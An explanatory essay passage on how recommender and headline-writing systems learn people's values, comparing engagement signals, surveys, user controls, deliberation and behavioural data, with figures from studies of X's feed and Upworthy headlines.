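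In a later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users directly about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, in autumn 2024. They used a language model to identify the same values in posts, then calculated how closely the ranking of values in the posts matched the users' own ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

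Posts from the accounts people followed had a correlation of 0.302 with their stated values. For the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts, the correlation was −0.150. The researchers then looked at which posts people responded to:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts promoted by the algorithm | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
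| Posts the person replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Likes and reposts matched people's values much better than replies did, probably because people often reply to posts they disagree with. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so the algorithm may have treated arguments as a sign of interest and shown people more of them. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested that explanation experimentally, and their data on personal engagement cover only 961 events from 149 people. In a repeat of the study, the correlation for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

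A developer who combines likes, reposts and replies into one engagement score loses information that is useful for learning values. Following an account or reposting something, for example, is more deliberate than sending a quick reply.

### A fair test of the wrong thing

Despite randomised tests, the model mentioned earlier put "shocking" in 43.7% of its headlines. That study, *From What Works to Why It Works* by Tong Wang, K. Sudhir and Hengguang Zhou, used 23,437 headlines from Upworthy's archive, according to ScienceBlog.

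If headlines with "shocking" beat their rivals in 55% of tests, a model that always wrote the likelier winner would use the word every time, even though it lost 45% of the tests. Training can therefore make a model overuse a word that attracts only slightly more clicks, even if no delivery algorithm favoured that word. The clicks also show only that a headline made people curious, not whether they were glad they had read the article.

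To reduce the problem, the researchers had a language model suggest why some headlines do better, for example because they leave a question unanswered. They kept the explanations that improved the results and used them to guide the fine-tuning. Human judges preferred the new model's headlines in 38% of comparisons and the ordinary fine-tuned model's in 31.5%. The new model also produced less clickbait, without being trained specifically to avoid it. But the explanations came from the same click data, so the method improves the pursuit of clicks more than it changes the goal.

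*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) reports a similar problem in a system that writes personalised headlines. When the researchers removed the part of the reward that measured quality, the predicted-click score rose from 11.38 to 12.79, the highest in the comparison, but many of the headlines no longer matched their articles. Rewarding predicted clicks didn't keep the headlines accurate, so the designers had to reward accuracy separately.

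### Asking people instead

Platforms can ask people what they want. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that many companies survey users about individual posts and train models to predict their answers. The experts also agreed that using these predictions in ranking can make users more likely to stay.

The companies need predictions because few people answer surveys, which creates another selection problem. People who answer may differ from people who don't, and inviting people at random can't fix that because they can still decline. A survey inside an app also misses everyone who has left. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, those who left include people who had become worse off using the app than not using it, so a survey of the remaining users would overstate the app's benefits.

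Survey answers have their own biases. Adomavicius and colleagues shifted star ratings, which are a kind of survey answer, by changing a number on the screen. People may also give the answer they think a researcher wants. Even a sincere answer may express a preference that others would object to. When Milli and colleagues selected the ten tweets each person most wanted from the 20 or so that person had judged, the result was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based selection. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the person's political opponents. Attacks on the person's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A larger pool might have included more civil posts from opponents that people wanted to read.

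User controls, such as a "show less" button, let people object without waiting for a survey. But they work only on items the platform has already shown, and the data they produce over-represents people willing to adjust their settings. Users' satisfaction with the controls isn't good evidence that they work. Stray and colleagues pointed out in their 2022 review that fake controls can make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice the effects of real controls even when those effects are large. The review also discusses the case of someone with an eating disorder who explicitly asks for dieting videos, where following the request could harm the person.

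Deliberation gives people time to hear arguments and weigh one aim against another before they answer. It comes closest to asking what people would endorse on reflection, but very few people take part. Those who can spare a weekend to discuss news feeds are unlikely to be typical, and even if organisers invite people at random and pay them, some will refuse. A small group also can't judge a million videos, so it will produce general principles that an engineer has to turn into a ranking. The discussion also exposes participants to a selection of speakers and evidence, which can change what they believe.

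### What behaviour still offers

Behaviour has advantages over all of these methods. It is abundant, and it covers people who would never fill in a questionnaire. Platforms can also learn preferences from it that no survey would have room to cover, such as which of two cello recordings someone prefers.

Some behaviour is also harder to fake than a claim because it takes time or money, such as finishing a ten-hour documentary series or buying a concert ticket. Clicks take almost no time or money, so they are weaker evidence of what people value. Spending time on something doesn't guarantee that people endorse it, though, because the moreish sessions in Kleinberg and colleagues' model also take up hours that people would rather have spent on something else.

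Behaviour can also be a more accurate guide to people's preferences than a survey. Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say, partly because stated preferences may not predict what people do. A woman might tell a researcher that she wants more foreign films, then spend every evening happily rewatching an old sitcom. She may really prefer the sitcom, and her survey answer may describe the person she would like to seem. Gorman and Armstrong note that Netflix began with people's ratings of DVDs but found their behaviour more useful for its business. Netflix's experience is evidence that behaviour predicts what subscribers will do, but not that it shows what they value.

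A platform can use a small amount of survey data to interpret a large amount of behavioural data. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even limited extra data could help a platform learn which of its content resembles crisps and which resembles salad. For example, it could ask a random sample of users the next morning whether they were glad of what they had watched. If most were glad of long sessions of cooking videos but regretted long sessions of crash videos, the platform could stop counting an hour of each as equally good.
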